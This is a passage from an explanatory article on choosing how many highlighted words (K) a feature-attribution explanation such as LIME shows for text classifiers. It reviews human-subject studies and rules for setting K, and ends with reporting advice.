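Doubling the list made no consistent difference. The two largest changes, about four percentage points each, went in opposite directions. Each figure comes from 720 or 810 judgements, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. With LIME's default of 5,000 perturbed texts, the workers' confidence hardly changed either. Nguyen didn't test lists shorter than ten words, so the experiment can't show whether three or five would have been enough.

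Which words were highlighted mattered more than how many. In another test on film reviews, Nguyen replaced some of the gradient method's ten words with random ones. Accuracy fell from 86% to 80% with two words replaced, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. Each replacement removes a good word as well as adding a bad one, whereas a longer list only adds words, so the result is stronger evidence against poor rankings than against long lists.

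Sometimes the right words didn't help workers guess the network's prediction. The network had classified one post from the atheism newsgroup as Christian, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "proofs". All of them were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, but most workers couldn't have known that, and they guessed "atheism". Highlighting more words of the same kind would probably not have helped. Nguyen suggests also showing words that counted against the prediction, such as "atheists", or how often each word occurs in the two classes.

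Explanations that did better in automatic deletion tests tended to help people guess, but the correlations were modest. For film reviews that the network had correctly classified as positive, the correlation was only 0.16. For posts, the corresponding correlation was −0.16, meaning that people guessed slightly worse with explanations that did better in the deletion test. So the list length that scores best on such a test may not be the best length for a reader.

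### Showing the words without the text

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, varied length over a much wider range but hid the rest of the text. They used a self-explaining model, in which one part selects words, called the rationale, and another part classifies the text from those words alone. They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and made rationales of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each review's length, along with random selections of the same lengths for comparison.

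The 110 workers saw only the selected words, with dots replacing the rest, and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, because different selections from it would gradually have revealed the whole text.

At 10%, workers guessed correctly 61% of the time from the rationales and 63% from the random words. At 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, accuracy averaged across positive and negative reviews was about 69%, 77%, 80% and 81% for the rationales, and 67%, 70%, 71% and 74% for the random words. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest rationales are not the best for people and that the benefit levels off at around 40%.

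The difference between 61% and 63% is small enough to be due to chance. The paper reports a significant difference between rationales and random words, but that test compares how often workers answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. It is safest to conclude that the shortest rationales were no better than random words.

This result may have more to do with which words were selected than with how many. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each length, so the 10% rationale wasn't simply the top-ranked half of the 20% one. If people learn no more from the selected tenth of a review than from a random tenth, the model probably selected unhelpful words. A better method might have done well with the same number of words.

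Percentages also don't show how long these rationales were. The reviews come from the same collection as the film reviews in ERASER, which average 774 tokens. A 10% rationale of such a review has about 77 tokens, nearly eight times LIME's default of ten words, and a 40% rationale has about 310. These results are for one dataset and one model, and they don't carry over to ten highlighted words in a text that the reader can still see.

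Much shorter lists have worked even when people couldn't see the text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed people only the three words or short phrases that most supported a confident prediction by a convolutional network, and asked them to guess the class. They used 100 Amazon product reviews and 100 abstracts of scientific papers, half of each misclassified, and counted a guess as correct if it matched the network's prediction. A correct guess scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if unsure, a wrong guess scored −1 or −0.5 in the same way, and "no preference" scored 0.

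The three words chosen by LIME scored 0.69 on the product reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts, the best result on both. Random words scored 0.06 and 0.07. Under this scoring, an average of 0.69 means that at least 69% of the answers were correct. The film study used different texts and classifiers, so its scores can't be compared directly with these. But these results show that people don't always need 40% of a text to guess a classifier's output.

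Phrases often did better than single words in this experiment. On the abstracts, one method that uses the network's internals scored 0.26 with three words and 0.44 with three phrases. Part of the gain may come from showing more text, since each phrase had two to four words. Random phrases also scored higher than random words on the abstracts, at 0.29 compared with 0.07.

### Catching a mistake

Asking readers to guess a classifier's output is a useful test of whether they understand it, but it doesn't test whether they notice when the output is wrong. Nguyen's misclassified film reviews come closest to testing that, because to guess the network's answer, a worker who read the review correctly would have to see that the network had been misled. Workers guessed the network's wrong answer 47% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 80% of the time with LIME's ten words. With 20 words,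 the figures were 42% and 79%. LIME's highlights clearly helped workers guess the output, but highlighting 20 words instead of ten didn't help further.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people a harder version of this task. They chose predictions where the classifier's confidence was below 0.7 and showed people the predicted probabilities, the three strongest items for the prediction and the three strongest against it. People had to guess the true class without seeing the text. With LIME's words, the average score was 0.02 on the product reviews and −0.02 on the abstracts, about the same as with random words.

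On the product reviews, LIME's average was 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. This is roughly what we would expect if people mostly accepted the prediction, perhaps because they had little else to use. One review complained that the handles of a kitchen tool "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". LIME listed "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps" as support for a positive label, and "not", "else" and "someone" as evidence against it. A reader with only this list could not see that "comfortably" came from a complaint. Listing more words might have made the contradiction more obvious, but seeing the words in their sentences would have resolved it.

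Extra information can make people worse at catching errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first of their four experiments had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

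People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow the model more closely when doing so would have improved their own estimates. For two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was much too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct it than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartments. When they added a note pointing out the odd combinations of rooms, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the coefficients became better at correcting its mistakes. For text, this suggests letting readers judge the document before they see the list, whatever its length.

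However, the experiment doesn't test K directly. The two-feature display completely described a two-feature model, whereas a two-word LIME list usually leaves out words the classifier uses.

### Choosing between two classifiers

In one study from the original 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The choice was between the classifier that relied on newsgroup headers and a cleaned version, trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words by hand. The cleaned version was less accurate on the test posts (88.6% vs. 94.0%) but more accurate on the new web pages (69.0% vs. 57.3%), so anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier.

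Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and each condition had 100 workers. Most workers chose the better classifier, and did so more often with LIME than with the greedy method. They also did better when a program picked posts whose explanations covered many important words with little repetition than when the posts were picked at random. Because every explanation had six words, the study doesn't show whether three or twelve would have worked as well. Each worker also saw up to 36 words from each classifier, so a suspicious word had many chances to appear.

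Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested the same idea with one text at a time and three words or phrases per explanation. On the product reviews, people were no better at identifying the better of two networks with LIME than with random words, and no other method was significantly better either. The shorter lists may be part of the reason, but the worse network's flaw was also harder to see. It had not been trained for long enough, whereas the newsgroup classifier gave large weights to words like "Posting" and "Host".

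The researchers also noticed that people preferred the explanation with more evidence when two made about equally good sense. A method based on decision trees did badly in this task, possibly because it gave fewer items for the better network. Lists used to compare classifiers should therefore be the same length. Otherwise, the classifier that needs fewer words could look worse for that reason alone.

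*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) did vary the number of items. The researchers showed 796 crowd workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the researchers tested both on New York listings. Each worker made ten comparisons, using explanations with 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features.

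They found no evidence that the number of features mattered. They estimated its effect at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If the estimate is the change in log-odds for each added feature, the interval is too wide to rule out an important effect. Going from one feature to 19 could raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 75% at the upper end of the interval, or lower it to 37% at the lower end.

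The explanations in this study also gave people little help at any length. Workers were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP, 50.9% with one of the simple linear models and 54.8% with random numbers presented as an explanation. Dinu and colleagues think some people may have picked the model with the lower displayed error, despite instructions not to. If the explanations were mostly unhelpful, we wouldn't expect longer ones to make much difference.

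### Repairing a classifier

A longer list has a clearer advantage when the reader is looking for words to remove. In the second LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers ten posts with ten words listed for each, and asked which words the newsgroup classifier should not use. The researchers deleted the chosen words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Ten people worked on the original classifier, producing ten new versions. Five people then worked on each of those, and another round brought the total to 250.

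The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three took just under 11 minutes. When the program chose posts that covered many important words, workers removed an average of 200 words in each series of three rounds, compared with 157 when it chose posts at random.

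K was ten throughout, so people saw at most 100 words from ten posts in each round, or 300 over three rounds. With K = 6, the maximum would have been 180, fewer than the 200 words people removed. Showing more posts could have made up the difference, and might have been better for finding words that recur. For this task, the total number of different words a person sees probably matters more than the length of any one list.

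Mistakenly deleting a harmless word also usually does little damage when many others remain, which is a reason to accept a longer repair list with some noise in it. Someone who has to justify a decision about one document has less reason to accept that noise.

Reporting only one item is enough to reveal some flaws. In a third study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the important parts of each picture visible. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The classifier also had a single obvious flaw, which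 would be easy to find with almost any K.

### Misreading the highlights

People can misread an explanation even if every weight in it is correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of short sentences in shades of red, with darker red for greater importance. They asked readers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. The shades were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the shade didn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

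In the first study, 50 people each rated 150 English sentences. The shade had by far the largest effect, as it should, but other things also changed the ratings:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed their own judgement with the model's.
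- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment, as people got used to the range of colours.

A German study with 25 people confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice. A third study, with 60 people and gradient-based weights instead of random ones, also found an effect of word length. In the example review, "not" and "bad" have three letters each, so readers of a coloured display might think them less important relative to "great" than their weights indicate.

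Two of the English studies also found that a word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the others in the sentence. If the same is true of short lists, changing K could alter how important "great" looks even if its weight stays the same. Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. Cutting a list to K words sharpens the contrast between highlighted and unhighlighted words, because the first word left out gets no highlight even if its weight nearly equals that of the last word included.

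Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since every word gets the same space for its bar. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to compensate for people's errors, which removed the drift over time but replaced one word-length bias with another. Neither display corrected most of the other distortions. LIME can show both a bar chart, which is better for comparing weights, and the highlighted text, which is better for seeing the words in context.

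A bar chart helps only if its labels are legible. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, drew LIME and SHAP charts for Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, and used text-recognition software to read 200 words in each language. With the default settings, between 82% and 98% of the characters came out wrong, because the plotting library reversed the words or broke up connected letters. The weights were correct, but no choice of K would have made those charts useful. A mid-2026 version of the library fixes the default display for Arabic and Persian. The study did not test the charts with human readers.

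### Whether a limit of seven items applies

One possible argument for short lists comes from memory research. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people could repeat back about seven unrelated items just after hearing or seeing them. Later estimates are often closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. By this argument, a list of ten words would be too long for a reader who can hold only seven in mind.

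But those experiments took the items away before asking people to recall them. A LIME list stays on the screen, so the reader can look at any word again and only has to remember what carries over from one step to the next. Someone adding up the weights keeps one running total, whether the list has six words or ten, and the program can print that total. Comparing two classifiers over six documents is harder, because the reader has to remember what the earlier documents suggested. That difficulty depends on the number of documents as well as on K.

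It is also unclear what should count as one item. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks", and lists their form, number and organisation as separate factors that may affect its usefulness. "Not" and "bad" are two entries in LIME's list, but a reader may understand "not bad" as one idea. Listing them together would then reduce the number of chunks without removing either word.

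Longer explanations have drawbacks even when they stay in view. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes experiments in which people checked whether an output was consistent with an input and an explanation. Any increase in the explanation's complexity made people slower and less satisfied. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), separates length into the number of lines in a set of rules and the number of terms in each line. Checking rules takes more reasoning than reading a list of weighted words, so each extra word in a LIME list probably adds less time.

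The experiments on prices and on highlighted words don't support a fixed limit near seven. In a later analysis of their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the group who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. Eight is close to the supposed limit, yet people seemed overloaded. Nguyen's workers guessed about as well with 20 highlighted words, far above the limit, as with ten. This is probably because readers can take in highlighted words at a glance but have to do arithmetic with coefficients. A reader who only needs the gist of a prediction can therefore cope with a longer list than one who has to work out how the score would change.

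## Setting the number of words for each text

Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant in 2016 and left it to others to vary it by reader or by text. Most people have used a fixed number since. A LIME tutorial on nbviewer uses at most 6 features. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list values from earlier studies, including 5, 6, 10 and 11. The 11 was a quarter of the average text length in one dataset. These values seem to be mostly convention, but Bastings and colleagues had a better reason for using 1 and 2 in their shortcut experiments, because each rule they planted had one or two tokens.

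Below, we apply each rule for choosing K to the ten-word review. Unless stated otherwise, all perturbed texts count equally, and a score of exactly 0.50 counts as positive.

### Fixed numbers, shares and thresholds

A fixed K makes lists easy to compare, but it ignores the words' weights. Kamp and colleagues object that a fixed number can cut a list between two words of nearly equal weight, or can fill it with words that hardly matter.

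Reporting a fixed share of the words makes K depend on the length of the text, which may have little to do with the prediction. A share of 20% gives two words for the review, "great" and "slow". If the reviewer added ten more words that the classifier ignores, the list would grow to four.

A third option is to report every word whose weight exceeds a threshold. One of the studies that Kamp and colleagues describe used 0.1. If we ignore the sign of the weights, this threshold selects "great", "slow" and "weak". At LIME's default bandwidth it also selects "not" and "bad", whose weights are larger there. Weights tend to be smaller in longer texts. With TF-IDF, for example, each word has a value of 0.32 in a text of ten equally valued words, but only 0.10 in a text of 100. The same threshold could therefore select no words from the longer text.

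Setting the threshold relative to the largest weight avoids that problem. A threshold of 10% of the weight of "great", or 0.035, keeps exactly the six words the classifier uses. But a threshold of 15% would drop "acting", and a user who doesn't know the classifier's formula can't tell which percentage is right.

### A target for the surrogate's fit

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the perturbed texts and showing the user the result. A program can also use this estimate to choose K, adding words until R squared reaches a target. This needs no new queries, because the program already has the scores.

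For the review, a target of 0.90 gives five words: "great", "slow", "weak", "not" and "bad". The default bandwidth also gives five. At the default bandwidth, six words reach 0.954, which meets a target of 0.95. If all texts count equally, even the full list reaches only 0.945.

The target could instead be a share of the full surrogate's fit, a target that some list can always reach. However, if the full surrogate reproduces only 40% of the variation, a list with 95% of that fit reproduces 38%, so the user needs to see both the share and the absolute fit.

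This rule produces long lists when many words have small effects. In the earlier long review, where twelve words each add 0.04 and three each subtract 0.05, reaching 0.90 takes eleven words, one more than LIME's default. That list is a fair description of the classifier, but it may be longer than a reader wants.

### The smallest set whose removal changes the prediction

Martens and Provost discuss the practice of listing the ten highest-weighted words in a linear classifier. They argue that it is better to list the smallest number of top words whose removal changes the class. In one of their examples, deleting six words from a web page ("welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult") changes its label from adult to non-adult. Their explanations often have about a dozen words.

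Martens and Provost's search program, SEDC, first deletes each word on its own and reports any whose deletion changes the class. It then takes the unsuccessful deletion that moved the score furthest toward a change of class, and tries deleting each of the other words along with it. It repeats this step up to 30 times, always extending the most promising set so far and skipping sets that contain an explanation it has already found. They prove that for a linear classifier that uses only the presence of words, the smallest explanation SEDC finds is as small as possible.

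For the ten-word review, K is 1, but there are three one-word explanations. Deleting "great" lowers the score to 0.30, and deleting either "not" or "bad" lowers it to 0.45, so each deletion makes the review negative. A display that showed only "great" would hide the other two. The long review scores 0.63, so deleting any four of its twelve positive words brings it below 0.5, and there are 495 ways to choose those four.

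Redundant words can make SEDC report more words than necessary. In the version of the review with both "great" and "superb", deleting either word alone changes nothing, so SEDC would extend "acting" first. It could then report "acting", "great" and "superb", although deleting "great" and "superb" would be enough.

The rule also depends on a default class, the one a classifier assigns when a text contains no evidence for another. Martens and Provost explain only decisions for a non-default class. The example classifier's default is "negative", so the rule yields no words for "Slow plot, weak final scene".

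Lopardo and colleagues' method, FRED, deletes each word with a probability of 0.5 to make about 3,000 perturbed texts and calculates their average score. It then looks for the smallest set of words, up to ten, whose absence lowers that average by a chosen share, 15% by default, whether or not the label changes. For the review, the average is 0.425, so the drop must be at least 0.064. The texts without "great" average 0.25, a drop of 0.175, so FRED reports that word alone. Raising the required drop to 50% adds either "not" or "bad".

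Lopardo and colleagues prove that on a linear classifier, FRED never lists words that count against the prediction. They also prove that if a classifier requires several words to be present together, FRED reports only the one that occurs least often. They consider this reassuring, since removing any one of the words is enough to break that requirement. But a reader who sees only "not" can't tell that the classifier also requires "bad".

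The sample may be too small for longer lists. For any given set of ten words, there is a 95% chance that at least one perturbed text omits all ten. On average only three texts do, and the mean of three scores is very noisy. FRED also compares many sets, so a set can pass the test by chance.

The cap of ten words probably affected FRED's result for DistilBERT on IMDb reviews, where its lists covered 39% of the text, compared with 7% for RoBERTa. Deleting the DistilBERT lists lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, so FRED had probably reached the cap without finding a set of words that met its target. On RoBERTa, FRED's comprehensiveness was higher than LIME's (0.249 compared with 0.219), but LIME's lists covered only 4% of the text.

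### The smallest set that holds the prediction

The opposite approach looks for words that are enough to keep the label. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) finds a small set of words that preserves the prediction with high probability while the rest of the text varies. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) defines such explanations formally, with δ as the required probability. The paper notes that the whole input always qualifies and that larger sets are more likely to qualify, so the definition is useful only with a preference for small sets.

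Suppose we keep "great" in the ten-word review and delete each of the other words with probability 0.5. The review stays positive 81% of the time. It becomes negative when "slow" and "weak" both remain and the "not bad" bonus is lost. Keeping "not" as well raises the figure to 88%, and keeping "great", "not" and "bad" raises it to 100%. The rule therefore gives one word for δ = 0.80, two for 0.85 and three for 0.95. Setting δ to 0.95 also has the useful side effect of keeping "not" and "bad" together.

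Lists from Anchors can be unstable. In the reruns by Lopardo and colleagues, LIME's lists for one set of tweets had an average Jaccard index of 0.97, while Anchors' lists of the same length scored 0.49 on those tweets.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a stricter test, in which a sufficient input subset must reach the classifier's threshold when every other word is masked. To find one, the program repeatedly masks the word whose removal lowers the score least, until none are left. It then restores words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. Next, it masks the restored words and looks for another subset, stopping when the rest of the text no longer reaches the threshold.

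For the review, "great" is the last word the program masks and the first it restores. It scores 0.65 alone, so K is 1. Finding the first set takes 5,050 queries for a text of 100 words, about as many as LIME makes by default, and about 300,000 for a film review of 774 tokens. Carter and colleagues mask words by replacing them with an average numerical representation, which a user who can only submit text to the classifier could not do.

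They tested the method on neural networks that rate aspects of beer from written reviews. One review had three separate sets of words, each sufficient for a positive aroma rating. For one network, the most common sets included "grapefruit, mango, pineapple" and "wonderful, amazing". LIME's lists of the same length often scored well below the threshold, partly because LIME was not designed for this test. In the ten-word review, "great" is enough by itself to keep the label, but LIME's list "great, slow, weak" is not.

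*The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) raises a problem with looking for sets that share no words. If "tastes good" and "tastes refreshing" are each sufficient, the program can report only one of them, because both contain "tastes". The paper also warns that a set can seem sufficient only because the classifier reacts oddly to text with missing words.

A small set of words can give the same prediction as the full text, yet adding more of the original words can change it. "Great" scores 0.65, the same as the full review, but "great slow" scores 0.50. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set super-sufficient if the prediction stays within a tolerance ε of the original no matter which other words are put back. With ε = 0.05, the smallest such set for the review is "great", "not", "bad", "slow" and "weak". Of the removal and keeping rules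 here, only this one includes the opposing words, because if they were left out, putting them back could move the score by more than ε.

### The largest change in the output

Chrysostomou and Aletras let K vary from text to text without requiring the label to change. Their program ranks the words using any scoring method, such as LIME, and sets a maximum length. It masks the top word, then the top two, and so on up to the maximum, each time measuring how much the classifier's probabilities change. It reports the list of words whose masking changed the probabilities most.

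If we rank the review's supporting words first and remove words in that order, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.30 after we remove "great" and to 0.10 after we also remove "not". Removing "bad" leaves it at 0.10, and removing "acting" lowers it to 0.05. The total drop is largest after four words, so K = 4. If we rank words by the size of their weights, K = 1, because removing more words never produces a larger total drop.

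Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the rule on SST, MultiRC, AG (news articles) and Evidence Inference (abstracts of medical trials). The lengths in the table are averages over six scoring methods. The last two columns divide LIME's result with variable lengths by its result at the fixed maximum, so values above 1 are improvements.

| Dataset | Words per text | Maximum length | Length chosen | Length chosen, maximum doubled | Comprehensiveness ratio | Sufficiency ratio |
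|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 20% | 16% | 30% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| AG | 36 | 20% | 16% | 33% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 20% | 15% | 29% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 10% | 7.5% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The lists are shorter by less than one word on SST but by about 15 words on MultiRC. Comprehensiveness hardly improves, even though the rule chooses K using nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. The rule helps more when the listed words must form one continuous phrase, with LIME's comprehensiveness rising by a factor of 1.2 on AG and 1.3 on Evidence Inference.

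The fall on SST is odd, because the maximum length should be one of the options, and a rule that picks the largest change should then rarely do worse than always using the maximum. The cause may be an off-by-one error, though this is a guess based on the paper's notation. The paper writes the range of lengths as range(1,N), which in Python stops at N-1. If the program did the same, it could never choose the maximum length, and losing one word matters when the maximum is only three or four.

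Doubling the maximum roughly doubled the chosen length on every dataset. The rule does not penalize extra words, so it keeps any word that moves the output even slightly further, and K still depends largely on the maximum the user chooses. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried stopping once an extra word added little, but this did poorly on long texts because the program stopped too early. In the review, it would stop at "bad", which adds nothing to the drop, and miss "acting", which comes after it.

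Varying the scoring method helped more than varying the length. On MultiRC, the best single method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.42 at fixed length and 0.46 with variable lengths. Choosing the best method for each text raised it to 0.59 at fixed length.

A program can penalize extra words by dividing a set's influence by the number of words in it. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021) does this to decide how finely to divide a text into groups of related words. For the review, the drop per deleted word is 0.35 for "great", 0.275 for "great" and "not", and 0.15 for all four supporting words, so this rule would report only "great". Dividing by size strongly favors short lists, and a smaller penalty per word would give longer ones. The user then has to choose the penalty instead of K.

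### Peaks along the sentence

Kamp and colleagues choose K from the pattern of weights along the sentence. They report a word if its weight is higher than those of both neighbouring words and above the average for the text. The rule needs no number from the user and no new queries.

Kamp and colleagues tested the peak rule with DistilBERT on e-SNLI, whose texts average 21 tokens. Annotators had marked about four words per text as important, with a standard deviation of three. The rule selected an average of 4.5 words with Partition SHAP and 7.3 with Integrated Gradients. They consider both averages close to the human figure, though 7.3 is almost twice as high.

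The rule was judged by whether different explanation methods listed the same words. Agreement was calculated by taking, for each word on at least one list, the share of methods that included it, then averaging these shares. Compared with a fixed K of 4, the rule improved the summed agreement scores by 0.02 for a method that multiplies gradients by the input and by 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. The gains were larger against shorter fixed lists and disappeared when K was above 5. LIME and Partition SHAP already agreed well at a fixed K, and the rule mainly brought the two gradient methods closer to their level.

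Neither agreement between methods nor a length close to what people mark shows that a list of words is faithful to the classifier. Carter and colleagues found that the sentences people had marked in beer reviews often weren't enough to preserve the network's decision. The number of words people mark is therefore weak evidence of how many a classifier needs.

In the ten-word review, only "great" is a peak, so K is 1. "Not" and "bad" are tied, so neither is a peak, but in about half of LIME's runs "bad" scores slightly higher by chance and joins the list. The rule treats neighbouring words as parts of one signal and skips the weaker ones, which shortens the list but tends to separate pairs such as "not bad". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated words may not reflect how people group words into phrases, and plan to work on longer spans.

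### Why the rules disagree

The table collects the results for the review.

| Rule | K | Words |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's default | 10 | all |
| 20% of the text | 2 | great, slow |
| Weight above 0.1 in size | 3 | great, slow, weak |
| Surrogate fit of 0.90 | 5 | great, slow, weak, not, bad |
| Smallest removal that changes the label | 1 | great (or not, or bad) |
| FRED, default settings | 1 | great |
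| Anchors, δ = 0.95 | 3 | great, not, bad |
| Sufficient input subset | 1 | great |
| Super-sufficient set, ε = 0.05 | 5 | great, not, bad, slow, weak |
| Largest drop, supporting words first | 4 | great, not, bad, acting |
| Peaks | 1 | great |

Some of these lists depend on the label and others only on the scores. If the classifier's developer lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.35, the weights and the surrogate's fit would stay the same, so reaching a fit of 0.90 would still take five words. But "great" would now keep the review positive whatever else was deleted, so the Anchors list would shrink from three words to one. "Great" would also be the only word whose deletion alone changes the label, since deleting just "not" or "bad" no longer would.

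At a threshold of 0.20, the removal rule would remove two words, "great" and either "not" or "bad". The search for a sufficient input subset would return no words, because even an empty text would count as positive. A prediction further above the threshold can therefore need more words under a removal rule and fewer under a keeping rule. Neither number measures how many words the classifier uses, which is six throughout.

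Rules can also agree by accident. Four rules list only "great", which seems to explain everything in both the removal test and the keeping test because the effects of the other five words cancel exactly in the full review. If the reviewer had left out "slow", the review would score 0.80, and deleting "great" would lower the score only to 0.45.

### Reporting the list

A user can make the choice of K visible to readers as follows.

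1. **Choose the rule before looking at the words, and state it.** At K = 1 the review's list contains only praise, and at K = 3 it is mostly criticism, so someone who picks the length afterwards can pick the message. A removal rule suits a person who wants to contest a label, as long as the display includes the alternatives. A fit target suits someone who wants to predict how edits would change the score. A developer looking for flaws can simply use a long fixed list.
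2. **Show the fit.** Give R squared for the short list and for the full surrogate. For "great, slow, weak" these are 0.81 and 0.945.
3. **Show the weight left out, separately for each direction.** Using the full fit, that list omits 0.244 of supporting weight and 0.008 of opposing weight. A single net total could be close to zero even when the list omits strong words on both sides.
4. **Keep words that act together.** Delete pairs of words from the original text and compare each drop with the sum of the two single drops. Deleting "not" and "bad" separately lowers the score by 0.20 each time, but deleting both also lowers it by only 0.20, so the display should show them as one entry. For a text with 100 distinct words, testing six listed words against all the others takes 679 queries, including the single deletions. The test also finds redundant pairs such as "great" and "superb" if at least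 one of them is on the list, but it can miss groups of three or more.
5. **Let the reader expand the list.** Show the short list first and the remaining words on request, in order of weight, with all the weights taken from the full fit.
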